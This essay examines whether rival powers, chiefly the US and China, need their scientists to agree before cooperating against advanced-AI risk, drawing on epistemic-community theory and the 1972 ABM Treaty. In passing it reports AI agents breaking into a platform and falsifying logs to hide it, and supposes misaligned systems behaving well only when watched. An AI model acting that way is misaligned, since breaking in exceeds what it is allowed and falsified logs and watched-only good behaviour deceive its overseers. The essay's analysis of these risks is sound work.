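# Must Scientists Agree Before Rival Powers Cooperate? Epistemic Communities and the Threat from Advanced AI

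## The claim that scientists must agree before rivals cooperate

In international relations, an epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy aim. Peter Haas (1992) argued in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*, that such networks shape how governments understand their own interests when a problem is too technical for officials to judge alone. The issue's case studies included nuclear arms control, whaling, the ozone layer, food aid and banking rules. The precondition claim is related to Haas's theory but stronger. It holds that rival states cooperate against a common danger only after their scientists agree that the danger is real and on how large it is.

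The claim now bears on artificial intelligence. Some researchers fear that a highly capable AI system could escape human control, and the two countries that lead the field, the United States and China, compete over trade, military power and AI itself. If their scientists must agree before their governments cooperate, then the dispute among experts about that danger is an obstacle to averting it. Recent writing on AI also cites the 1992 literature. For example, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites Emanuel Adler's study of American and Soviet arms control experts, which appeared in the same special issue.

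### A chain of three links

The claim links convergence, adoption and cooperation. Convergence means that experts on the two sides move towards the same assessment of whether a danger exists, what causes it, how large it is and at what point it becomes catastrophic. Adoption means that each government accepts that assessment and reasons from it. Cooperation means that the governments then act together against the danger.

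Convergence is hard to observe, because two groups can sign one text and mean different things by it. Gabbott, in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, an essay on Chinese and Western approaches to AI ethics, notes that people who start from different places and perhaps disagree on abstract principles can often agree on specific statements. Convergence also does not require a single vocabulary. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues in *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) that states will never fully align on one definition of AI safety, yet China had by then taken part in two AI safety summits.

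Haas reports that his contributors drew on two schools of thought about when leaders adopt expert advice. One, from organisation theory, presumes that leaders who need information defer to whoever can give credible technical advice. The other, from the political literature, presumes that leaders defer only to advice that serves ends they already have or widens their coalition. If the second is right, scientists can agree for years without effect, until politicians find their agreement useful. Haas adds that shared knowledge enters policy when the people who hold it win posts in advisory and regulatory bodies and use them.

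The claim that scientists on both sides must agree before rivals cooperate goes further than the passage in Haas that best supports it. He wrote that before states can agree on whether and how to deal with a problem together, they "must reach some consensus about the nature and scope of the problem". This condition applies to states, and he did not require their scientists to agree first. In his theory, experts may persuade their own government, and its leaders may then persuade another government, even if that government's scientists have not agreed.

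Haas also wanted consensus on how the problem relates to other concerns. The American and Chinese governments lacked it at their first talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, which Beijing regards as a way of holding China back. Even if every scientist in both countries had agreed about runaway AI, the two governments would still have disagreed over export controls.

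Diplomats sort such meetings into tracks. Track 1 talks are between officials, Track 2 talks are between private experts, and Track 1.5 talks include both. The Geneva meeting was Track 1. Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024) reported roughly nine officials from each side and distinguished the meeting from the "track two" groups in which private participants from both countries were already talking. The Cold War model for Track 2 is the Pugwash conferences. The AI governance researcher Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh told Gabbott that American and Soviet scientists went on sharing their views there even when trust between the governments seemed very far away. Scientists can come to agree through Track 2 talks, but a bargain between states needs Track 1, because private experts cannot commit their governments. Track 1.5 matters to the claim because it lets scientists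 present an assessment to officials who might adopt it.

### Rivals, and how far they go together

Two states are rivals when each treats the other's gain in power as its own loss and plans for possible conflict between them. Allies who compete for customers are not rivals in this sense. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, and the United States and China are now. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Ding, 2025) describes both countries as investing heavily in AI at home while seeking to control the inputs it depends on.

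Rivalry makes governments distrust each other's warnings. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to restrict a capability "as being a trap". A government that distrusts a warning will want its own experts to confirm it, and this is probably the best reason to think that scientists on both sides must agree. Between allies, one country's scientists might be enough.

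How plausible the precondition claim seems also depends on how much cooperation it refers to. Four grades are enough here, ordered from least to most demanding for a government.

Talking requires the least of governments. They can exchange views without reaching a concrete agreement, as the two delegations did in Geneva.

Notifying means that each government promises to tell the other when something has gone dangerously wrong. This is harder, because it exposes failures. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, said that for an AI version, both governments would have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one alerts the other. He thought the work would probably need dedicated technical staff.

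Exchanging test methods means each side shows the other how it examines a system for dangerous behaviour. A state that does this makes its rival's technology safer and may reveal something about its own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) recalls a Cold War parallel, in which the United States shared information about permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because a lock on a Soviet warhead protected Americans as well.

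The highest grade of cooperation is for a government to accept limits on its own programme, because it gives up something it could otherwise build or do. Some limits restrict governments far more than others. In Peru in November 2024, the American and Chinese governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which rules out one use but leaves development unrestricted. Some limits are not even written down, such as the understanding on human involvement in military decisions that VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* described after the Shenzhen summit of November 2026.

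A government reaches a grade when it does what the grade describes, and an announcement shows only intent. The dialogue that Washington and Beijing set up in 2026 illustrates the difference. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed on an alert channel and that an exchange of testing practices is expected. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports no commitment to slow development.

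### Necessary, sufficient or only helpful

People who say that scientific agreement "comes before" cooperation may mean one of three things, and different evidence would refute each. Here *A* stands for agreement about a danger among scientists on both sides, and *C* stands for cooperation between the rival governments against that danger, at a specified level.

If agreement is necessary, *C* never happens without *A*, so P(*C* | not *A*) = 0. One clear case of rivals reaching the stated grade of cooperation while their scientists still disagreed would refute this, provided it concerned the same danger. The Peru accord does not qualify, although Chinese officials had dismissed runaway AI only six months earlier, because a rule that keeps machines out of nuclear command addresses a different danger. We shouldn't expect agreement to be necessary for talks, since governments often talk because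 they disagree, but the claim is a serious one when applied to limits.

The claim may mean that agreement is sufficient for cooperation, so that *C* always follows *A*, or P(*C* | *A*) = 1. A case in which the scientists agreed and the governments did not cooperate would refute it. Haas mentions one from commodity trade, where new knowledge produced a consensus that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempt to coordinate policy collapsed. A defender could reply that only agreement on the need for cooperation should count. Haas gives even this narrower version little support, since he held that the distribution of power between states strongly affects how far their behaviour follows what the experts want.

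Agreement may only help, by making cooperation likelier or quicker: P(*C* | *A*) > P(*C* | not *A*). Refuting this would take a comparison across many dangers, showing that rivals cooperated as often and as soon where their scientists disagreed as where they agreed. The 1992 issue attempted a small version of this comparison. It compared policymakers' beliefs and behaviour within one country over time, and compared countries with active expert communities to countries without them. Few later studies did the same. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most research had kept to groups of scientists and to single case studies. A single case can refute the claim that agreement is necessary, or the claim that it is sufficient, but it shows very little about how much agreement helps. And a researcher who picks cases because experts were prominent in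 them is unlikely to find rivals who cooperated without experts.

Chatham House presents scientific exchange as helpful to cooperation on AI rather than as a precondition for it. It credits scientist-led exchanges with making dialogue possible alongside geopolitical rivalry, and says their future value depends on whether the findings reach concrete policy. It also warns that policymakers can co-opt, re-frame or blame supposedly independent expertise, which is a reason to doubt that agreement among scientists will have the same effect in every country.

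A common cause can mislead anyone who tests these versions of the claim against history. Haas observed that leaders often turn to experts only after a crisis or shock. The same shock can move both scientists and governments, so agreement may come before cooperation without causing it. The Los Angeles Times reported something similar in May 2026, when alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is unusually capable of cyberattacks, prompted discussions about reviving the AI talks. Crediting the scientists in such a case would require evidence that officials changed their minds because of what the scientists told them.

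The other problem is that "agree" can be stretched to fit almost any case. Before almost any treaty, a historian can find some scientists on each side who agreed, and after it some who still did not. Requiring unanimity would be too strict, since Haas allowed for intense debate inside an epistemic community as long as its members share a knowledge base, but a few like-minded delegates at a conference are not enough. Unless the tester says beforehand which experts count, what they have to agree on and by what date, the claim that agreement is necessary can be defended against any evidence.

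### The danger in question

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States. Unlike nuclear weapons, which governments built themselves, advanced AI is developed largely by private companies, which hold much of the best evidence about it. A government must get that evidence from them before it can adopt anyone's assessment. This is why Triolo's requirements for an incident channel start with compulsory reporting by companies.

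Engineers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They adjust it over many rounds towards outputs that score well, and what it learns can differ from what they wanted. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. According to a Reuters report relayed by VOA, in 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The episode is better evidence of unintended conduct than of unintended aims, which are much harder to establish from outside.

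Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A misaligned system is not out of control as long as its operators can still switch it off and retrain it. The fear is mainly about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. The Trump administration uses "superintelligence", or SI, for AI in general, so an agreement with that word in its title may deal with ordinary systems.

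*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* states, "No state has an interest in its rivals losing control of ASI." A better AI weapon benefits its owner, but a system that nobody can stop might attack networks and infrastructure in any country, including the one that built it. Each state therefore has a reason to spread solutions to the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. The United States and China matter most because, as Ding notes, they together account for most global AI advancement.

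Loss of control over AI can unite two governments only if both believe it is a danger, and experts still dispute that. Haas observed that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, political merits tend to decide an issue more than technical ones. He also noted that leaders can use statistics to justify a "wait and watch" policy and leave the responsibility to their successors. If scientists must agree first, governments will delay for as long as the dispute lasts, perhaps until an accident settles it. If agreement helps but isn't necessary, the two governments can take precautions while their scientists still disagree.

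## What makes a group of experts an epistemic community

Whether a dispute among experts hinders cooperation depends on which experts have to agree. Haas's standard is stricter than "scientists in the field". Members of an epistemic community need an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers can use. They may come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists, but they share four things, each with a different role.

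Members' values give them a reason to act in public affairs. Their beliefs about what causes the problem let them trace how a given policy would change the outcome. Their tests of validity are the criteria they use to decide whether a claim holds. They pursue their policy aim presumably because they think people will be better off for it.

The group defines its own tests of validity, which outsiders may know about but be unable to apply. Haas therefore did not claim that epistemic communities are right, only that they supply agreed knowledge, which need not be true. He studied their political influence rather than the correctness of their advice. Two governments could cooperate because their experts share the same mistaken belief.

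### From uncertainty to institutions

Haas explained the influence of these groups by a sequence of uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. He meant in particular the uncertainty that arises when a state's success depends heavily on what other states choose, or when its actions have many consequences that nobody can fully estimate. His examples include how to avert nuclear destruction and how to respond to a suspected threat to the ozone layer. Besides guessing a rival's intentions, leaders in this position need to understand a physical or social process, how it connects with other processes, and what would follow from acting or not acting.

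Haas called the account that experts give leaders "interpretation" because it is neither guesswork nor raw data, and the experts' wider view of the world colours it. Experts can show leaders who would win and lose from a policy, or alert them to an interest they did not know their state had. They can also rule out some options as unworkable before politicians choose. Some leaders ask for advice only to justify a policy they have already picked, and to have someone to blame if it fails. Haas thought that experts consulted for these reasons could still push policy towards aims the leaders did not start with.

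Institutionalisation is the stage at which members of the community win official posts. Adler and Haas (1992) argued in *Conclusion*, the closing article of the special issue, that epistemic communities keep their influence mainly through the institutions they help to create. Cooperation can then outlast the balance of power that first made it possible.

Cross doubts that uncertainty explains as much as Haas thought. She sees it as nearly constant in international politics, and argues that more of it does not reliably give experts more influence. In her view, leaders will listen to a community during a crisis only if it established itself beforehand.

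### Professions, interest groups and advocacy networks

Haas separated epistemic communities from similar groups by asking what their members have in common. The table restates his scheme.

| Group | Shared values | Shared causal beliefs | Agreed body of knowledge | Common interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Profession or discipline | No | Yes | Yes | No |
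| Interest group or social movement | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Coalition of officials | No | No | No | Yes |
| Legislature or government agency | No | No | No | No |

Economists are his example of a profession. They share training and methods but want different things from policy. Keynesians, a subgroup who favour using government spending to steady the economy, could form an epistemic community because they bring the same beliefs to a specific set of projects. Cross adds that a whole profession can never be an epistemic community, and that one profession may contain several rival ones.

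Whaling shows how an epistemic community differs from an interest group. M. J. Peterson's study in the special issue distinguished the cetologists, who study whales, from the managers of the whaling industry, who had an economic stake, and from the environmentalists, who lobbied against the industry for a cause. Only the cetologists based their policy on shared beliefs about how whale populations behave.

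An advocacy network, such as a human rights campaign, operates across borders, as an epistemic community can, but Cross says the network's members rely on shared values that come from idealism. Members of an epistemic community must derive their policy goals from their knowledge, and they lose authority with officials if those goals appear to come from anywhere else.

Haas proposed a practical test for telling an epistemic community from an interest group. If new evidence undermined the community's causal beliefs, its members would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. Dunlop (2011), in the handbook review chapter *Epistemic Communities*, treats this readiness to suspend advice as central to Haas's theory. Haas also thought that experts could hold out against an employer. In the ozone case, atmospheric scientists who worked for industry stood by their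 findings, which conflicted with their company's immediate economic needs.

### How experts moved governments around the Mediterranean

Haas developed the theory by studying the Mediterranean Action Plan, which coastal governments adopted in Barcelona in 1975 to protect the sea from pollution. Egypt and Israel both took part, though they had fought a war two years earlier. So did Greece and Turkey, though Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974 had infuriated Greece. The coastal governments also disagreed about pollution itself. France and Italy had most of the region's heavy industry, while poorer states, with Algeria among the most suspicious, feared that controls would hold back their own industries.

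The plan included joint research and monitoring by laboratories in both richer and poorer countries. Haas (1989) found in *Do Regimes Matter?* that the plan gave a group of experts power. They formed a coalition across borders and turned their governments towards new objectives, and the states' policies began to converge. In 1980 the governments extended the rules to pollution from land. These controls cost more than a ban on dumping from ships because they apply to factories and farms. Algeria later accepted them too.

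Some cooperation therefore came before the experts had much influence. Governments that distrusted each other first agreed to study the sea together, which required little of them, and the study programme strengthened the experts who later persuaded them to accept limits. Agreement among experts may have been a precondition for the limits, but it was not one for the joint monitoring.

Haas distinguished an epistemic community with an ecological outlook from several groups of natural scientists who allied with it, whereas many accounts credit the region's marine scientists as a body. The allied scientists shared some of the community's causal beliefs and policy concerns, but not all of them. Adler and Haas note that the ecologists drew up an agenda rich enough for other groups to gain from supporting it. The alliance thus rested partly on these gains.

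The case has two weaknesses as evidence for the precondition claim. First, the governments were enemies over land and borders, but none of them could use a dirtier sea against the others, so pollution control did not affect their security. Second, several authors have called the plan a success, but we cannot tell from the convergence of government policies whether the water improved.

### Bargaining, power and circular evidence

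Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging Conventional Explanations of International Cooperation*, another article in the special issue, argued that Haas and his colleagues had almost no theory of bargaining, even though experts ultimately exert their influence through it. He described an epistemic community as a natural coalition of "believers" that tries to grow into a winning coalition. Its members succeed by changing the perceived zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. This is compatible with Haas's theory. Sebenius accepted that the believers mainly want their policy adopted, rather than material gain, and he credited the theory with taking perception and learning seriously.

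His argument is a problem for the view that experts must agree before states can cooperate, because a government can accept a deal without sharing the other side's assessment. Suppose two states, X and Y, would each lose 100 units in a disaster, and each would give up 10 under a limit that prevents it. X's experts put the chance of disaster at 30 per cent and Y's experts put it at 5 per cent. The limit is worth 20 to X (30 minus 10), while Y loses 5 (5 minus 10). If X offers Y a concession worth more than 5 and less than 20, both governments come out ahead by their own estimates, even though their experts still disagree.

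Sebenius also notes that parties with different forecasts can both gain from an agreement that depends on future events. A government that thinks a certain warning sign very unlikely gives up little, by its own estimate, when it promises to stop work if the sign appears, and a government that expects the sign will value that promise highly. Both governments must be able to recognise the sign, so they still need a little shared science. Such a deal also gives the doubtful side a reason to exaggerate its doubts to get more in return for its promise.

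Cross's review collects other objections from critics. Haas's followers may take access to leaders for granted, and governments may handle uncertainty better than outside experts do. Members of an epistemic community may serve their careers, or may reflect their own country's culture and strategic interests instead of their expertise. This last objection, which Cross attributes to Ronald Krebs, is the most serious for rivals, because a government would suspect a rival's experts of exactly that.

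Cross argues that epistemic communities vary in strength, and that the strong ones are internally cohesive. She would measure cohesion by how competitively members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, and how far they share professional norms and a culture. Her examples come from the European Union, where senior military officials who receive instructions that would break a consensus often stay away from the meeting and send a deputy to read the instructions out. This is good evidence that professional ties can weaken national loyalty, but it comes from states that had already pooled part of their sovereignty, and American and Chinese officials do not work within a comparable institution.

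Dunlop's survey of the research supports Krebs in part. She cites a 2007 survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and Europe, in which Mitchell and colleagues found that the scientists' political values and national setting affected the policies they preferred. In her own work on growth hormones in cattle and on rbST, a hormone that raises milk yields, American and European expert communities interpreted the same evidence differently, and each side then used its own experts to justify a different policy. Separate national expert communities can therefore harden a disagreement between governments, even allied ones.

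The concept also faces a charge of circularity. If researchers notice an epistemic community only after it has won, its apparent influence is a result of how they chose their cases. The literature is open to this charge. Dunlop found some 638 works that cite Haas's introduction, but she reports that few researchers identify a community by its four shared beliefs, and that most use the term loosely for any group that gives policy advice. Haas's method partly answers the charge. Besides the comparison between countries, he told researchers to establish the members' beliefs from their early publications, testimony and speeches, and to follow the group before, during and after its period of activity. But he also suggested looking for members among the experts whose names recur on the delegation lists of intergovernmental meetings. Those people already have access to governments, so the search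 would miss experts who held the same beliefs but were never invited.

Haas conceded that power also limits experts' influence, and he described the room left for persuasion as the real subject of the 1992 issue. Adler and Haas similarly concluded that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support practices that experts have helped to spread. Experts can show a strong state a new way to pursue its interests, but it is much less clear that they can stop it from pursuing them.

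In his contribution to the issue, G. John Ikenberry studied the British and American economists and officials, most of them followers of Keynes, who helped to design the monetary system that governments agreed at Bretton Woods in 1944. Haas called this a limiting case, because it indicated that expert agreement was possible only in areas "removed from the political whirl". If politics could prevent expert agreement between Britain and the United States, which were wartime allies, it can presumably do so more easily between the United States and China, whose rivalry is partly over AI.

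The same case shows how loosely scholars apply the label. Haas treated Ikenberry's economists as one of two "epistemic-like" groups that mark the boundary of the concept, but Cross lists them as an epistemic community. If specialists cannot agree on a historical case, any judgment about whether a young and divided field such as AI safety qualifies has to be tentative.

### Do AI safety researchers qualify?

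AI safety researchers study the alignment problem and ways to keep AI systems open to correction. They work in universities, non-profit institutes and government bodies, and many are employed by frontier developers. Governments already consult them, so they have the recognised expertise that Haas required. Working for a company does not disqualify them, as the industry's atmospheric scientists showed, but it makes their motives easier to question.

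They largely meet the requirement of shared values. Almost all of them think that people should remain able to correct and stop AI systems, and that preventing a catastrophe is worth considerable sacrifice. They disagree about how to weigh the benefits of advanced AI against its dangers, and about whether it matters which country builds it first. Those differences become important once governments discuss limits, but a commitment to human control gives the group enough reason to act.

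AI safety researchers share only some causal beliefs. Most accept that a system can learn something other than what its developers wanted. They disagree about whether such errors grow into stable aims as systems become more capable, whether a system with those aims could escape control, and whether current methods of correction would still work by then. Haas suggested that where experts use mathematical models, a researcher could identify members of an epistemic community by checking whether their key variables and equations match. AI safety researchers fail this test because they have no common model that relates training methods and oversight to the chance of losing control.

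Of the criteria for an epistemic community, AI experts fall furthest short on shared tests of validity. They can agree on how to measure the behaviour of an existing system, because they can repeat the experiment, but they disagree about what counts as evidence about a system that nobody has built. Some accept a theoretical argument about what a highly capable agent would do, while others want a demonstration. Haas's own test is whether contrary evidence would lead the experts to suspend their advice, but they may disagree about which evidence is contrary. If a more capable model behaves well in every trial, one researcher might lower her estimate of the danger, while another might reply that a misaligned system would also behave well under observation. Unless they say beforehand which result would change their minds, no experiment can settle their disagreement.

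AI experts agree on modest policies but not on demanding ones. Testing systems for dangerous capabilities before release and reporting serious incidents have wide support in the field, but some experts want governments to halt development of the most capable systems, while others want to keep building them with better safeguards. Experts therefore have a common policy aim for the grades of cooperation where governments notify each other and exchange test methods, but not for the grade where governments accept limits.

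By this standard, AI safety researchers as a whole share a concern but are not yet an epistemic community in Haas's sense. Smaller groups within the field come closer. Those who want a halt because they think superintelligence would probably escape control agree on values, causes and policy. They also accept the same kind of theoretical argument as evidence, which satisfies Haas because he lets a community set its own tests of validity. But a narrower group has a weaker claim to speak for AI science, and a sceptical official can more easily treat it as a lobby.

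Machine learning as a discipline meets one of the four requirements. Its researchers share tests of validity, such as checking a model on data it did not see in training and asking other teams to reproduce the result. They agree on how training works, but surveys show that they disagree about the danger, and they have no common values or policy aim beyond those of any scientific profession. Haas would have expected this, since he distinguished disciplines from epistemic communities. His theory does not require machine learning researchers in general to agree before governments act. The ecologists in the Mediterranean did not have such broad agreement either, since the marine scientists who worked with them shared only some of their beliefs.

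## The missile defence treaty of 1972 as evidence for the claim

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow in May 1972, is the arms control case that best fits the precondition claim. An anti-ballistic missile destroys an incoming missile or its warhead in flight. The treaty let each side defend two sites, which a later agreement cut to one, and forbade a nationwide defence. Each government accepted limits on its own programme, the highest of the four grades of cooperation. *The Emergence of Cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traced the treaty to the theory that missile defences make nuclear war more likely, which American experts had worked out years earlier.

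### Why defences could make war more likely

The theory starts from deterrence, the idea that a government will not launch a nuclear attack if it expects devastating retaliation. Peace therefore depends on how many of the victim's missiles would survive the attack and reach their targets. Suppose countries X and Y have 1,000 missiles each, and 100 explosions would ruin either of them. If X struck first and destroyed 900 of Y's missiles, Y could still ruin X with the other 100, so X would gain nothing by striking.

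Now suppose each country has a defence that can stop 100 missiles. If X strikes first, its defence stops everything Y has left. If X waits and Y fires all its missiles at X's cities, the defence stops 100 and 900 get through. The defence is far more useful to the country that attacks first, and both governments know it. In a crisis, each would have a reason to fire first, even if neither wanted war. In calmer times, each would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defence, leaving both poorer and no safer.

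A defence that protects only missile silos can strengthen deterrence, because it leaves the victim of an attack with more weapons to strike back. The theory is therefore strongest as an argument against defending cities, which is what most people would want a defence to do.

Most senior American officers thought such theories "odd", according to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes, because they seemed to imply that the United States should leave its own cities undefended even if it learned how to protect them. Soviet leaders had the same objection. When President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for limits on missile defences at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin replied that defences save lives and that the two sides should limit the weapons that kill. His country had lost more than twenty million people in the Second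 World War, and its military doctrine included preparing to survive a nuclear war. The Soviet Union had also paraded what looked like a missile defence system in November 1964.

### How the American government adopted the theory

Some American scientists supported defences at first. In the early 1950s at least twenty physicists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology joined Project Charles, a military study which concluded that the country could defend itself against Soviet bombers and should hurry to do so. But while directing the staff of the Gaither study, a review of nuclear defence for President Eisenhower, the engineer Jerome Wiesner came to believe that no amount of defence would prevent an enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union was ready to match American efforts.

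Strategists reached a similar position by different reasoning. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, Albert Wohlstetter calculated how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers and missiles on the ground. The economist Thomas Schelling used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to argue that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants. In 1960 the journal *Daedalus* published a special issue on arms control. Its publishers quickly released an enlarged edition in early 1961, and the first 20,000 copies sold out.

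Adler describes what followed as an evolutionary process in which experts produce ideas, governments select some of them, and the selected ideas spread. The US government did most of its selecting under President Kennedy, who made Wiesner his science adviser and McNamara his defence secretary. McNamara came to see the arms race as a cycle in which each side's weapons led the other to build more. Even so, the government adopted the theory only in part. In 1967, the year of the Glassboro summit, the Johnson administration approved Sentinel, a light missile defence that it justified mainly by the danger of a Chinese attack.

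### How the theory reached Moscow

The first attempts at persuasion failed. At the 1958 Geneva conference on surprise attack, Western delegates often said they expected to convince the Eastern side by logical argument. A few years later, RAND researchers reported that Soviet military planners seemed to have no interest in this technical approach.

Private meetings then gave the Americans a second chance. Two of them, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at the 1964 Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, which Soviet scientists attended with their government's permission. A Soviet-American study group on disarmament, named after the chemist Paul Doty, began meeting in 1965 and continued over ten years. In 1964 and 1965 Soviet writers also published many articles on whether to change the country's military doctrine. The Soviet government at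 first rebuffed Johnson's proposal for talks but agreed to them in 1968. In April 1970 the United States proposed limiting missile defences to one or two bases per side, and the Soviet delegation immediately accepted the principle.

This timing fits Adler's account, but it does not establish that the theory changed Soviet minds. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both governments, and some observers think the Soviets first became interested in Western ideas about arms control in its aftermath. Adler himself gives other reasons why the Soviets signed. Their leaders saw that the Americans were ahead in technology, wanted formal parity with them, hoped for better relations with the West, and wanted to move money to the civilian economy. A government with those motives might have signed even if none of its experts believed that defences were dangerous. The spread of the theory to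 Moscow is therefore the weakest step in Adler's argument.

### An American community with many disagreements

Adler contrasts his case with studies of international epistemic communities because the experts who developed this theory were all American. The US government adopted it, and American officials and scientists then took it to the Soviet side. The United States asked for limits on defences when the Soviet premier rejected the reasoning for them. If the claim means that scientists on both sides must agree before a government proposes cooperation, this case contradicts it. The case does fit the weaker claim that they must agree before the treaty is signed, since some Soviet experts had probably accepted the American argument by then.

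The American experts also disagreed about much. Adler describes them as several factions that found common ground against rivals, chiefly strategists who thought a country could fight and win a nuclear war. Many of the scientists wanted disarmament and backed arms control as a temporary measure. Strategists within the group, such as Schelling, expected both countries to keep their nuclear weapons and wanted to make those arsenals safer.

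Their common theory did not even lead them to agree on missile defence. In 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, a system designed mainly to protect missile silos. Wohlstetter, whose studies had made the vulnerability of American forces a central worry, argued for it, while Wiesner co-edited a book against it. The strategist Herman Kahn, who favoured missile defence, complained that about ninety per cent of the scientists who usually spoke publicly on defence were opposed. His figure was a rough estimate, and he was unhappy with the opposition, but it suggests that a large majority of the most visible experts can be enough to influence policy even when a vocal minority disagrees.

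The experts did share a theory about a war that had never happened. They knew from Hiroshima and from weapons tests what a nuclear explosion does, but they could only infer how two nuclear powers would behave in a crisis, using models, calculations and game theory. Experts can therefore agree about a danger before any disaster, provided they accept the same kind of argument as proof. But nobody could check the theory against events, and the absence of a nuclear war since the treaty does not confirm it, because the superpowers had also avoided one before the treaty. The experts agreed on what would make a war more likely without having to agree on how likely it was. The precondition claim demands more, because it requires agreement on the size of a danger.

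### Cost and poor performance

Money and engineering offer a simpler explanation for the treaty. An attacker could add warheads and decoys more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors, so a nationwide defence would have been very expensive and given little protection. Neither government therefore gave up much by limiting it. The United States closed its only missile defence base in 1976, months after it became fully operational. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018), Johnson was already paying for the Vietnam War and his social programmes and wanted to avoid a costly race. He also feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back alone, so he had reason to seek a limit on both sides.

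Scientists still have some role in this explanation, since it was largely experts who judged that an attacker could overwhelm the defences. But rivals can agree on that judgement much more easily than on a theory of how leaders behave in a crisis. Each side could reach it by testing its own interceptors, without hearing from the other side's scientists.

Cost does not explain why the two governments limited defences much more tightly than offensive missiles, which were also expensive. A separate agreement signed at the same time froze the number of launchers but left each side free to put more warheads on each missile and to make missiles more accurate. Adler's account explains this difference better than cost does, because the theory singles out defences as dangerous.

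However, the theory also condemns accurate missiles with many warheads, since they make it easier to destroy an enemy's forces in a first strike. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, notes that the race in these technologies continued through the 1970s and 1980s, and that by 1985 Schelling was complaining that arms control had gone off course. This would be a strange result if the search for stability had driven the talks. Cameron argues that the superpowers used arms control mainly to preserve their joint dominance, which they thought three things threatened: the dispute over Germany, the spread of nuclear weapons to other states, and growing impatience with the costs of the Cold War among their allies and at home. On his account, the superpowers' political interests had to coincide, and their scientists' theories mattered less. The governments seem to have followed the theory only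 where it condemned weapons they could spare.

### A treaty with several purposes

Officials in Nixon's government disagreed about why it wanted the treaty. Maurer distinguishes those who sought stability from those who sought advantage over the Soviet Union. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought missile defences were dangerous no matter who had them. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought superior American electronics would eventually produce a far better system than the Soviets could build, and wanted the full Safeguard plan of twelve sites.

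Congress forced Laird and Packard to change their position. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase of Safeguard, and the vice-president cast the deciding vote. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for twelve sites, so they began to favour a strict limit that would hold the Soviets to the same low level. When senators seemed more willing to pay in 1970, they regretted the offer of a strict limit, and in 1971 the Defense Department demanded four American bases for every Soviet one. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger judged that the Soviets would accept only equal limits.

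The final text let each group believe it had won. Smith and Rogers got limits they hoped would be permanent. Laird and Packard kept a base, the right to test interceptors and research more exotic defences, and a clause that allowed either country to withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. They treated the treaty as a pause until American technology and politics were ready. The United States used the clause in 2001, and the treaty ended the following year.

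Scientists influenced Laird and Packard indirectly. Many testified to Congress against missile defence, and a scholar whom Adler cites found that this testimony discredited the administration's simple argument that more arms mean more security. Together with protests by people living near the proposed sites, the testimony changed what Laird could get from Congress, but it did not change his beliefs about missile defence. Some American officials thus supported the treaty without accepting the theory behind it, which suggests that Soviet officials could have done so too.

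The case is good evidence that expert agreement helps. Without the American experts, the superpowers would probably still have tried to control costs, but they would have been less likely to make defences the main thing they limited. The case is weak evidence that agreement on both sides is necessary, because cost, parity and better relations could have been reason enough for Moscow. Maurer calls the evidence on Soviet motives limited and mixed. Stronger evidence would require Soviet records of officials whose scientists had persuaded them to change their position.

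### Maas on military AI

Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence*, draws three lessons from nuclear weapons. The first is that states can slow the spread of a weapon by building norms against it into institutions. The second, which is closest to Adler's argument, is that organised epistemic communities can "effectively catalyze arms control". The third concerns "normal accidents", failures that complex systems produce even when nobody makes an unusual mistake. Maas expects many military AI systems to suffer them, so he considers promises of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate.

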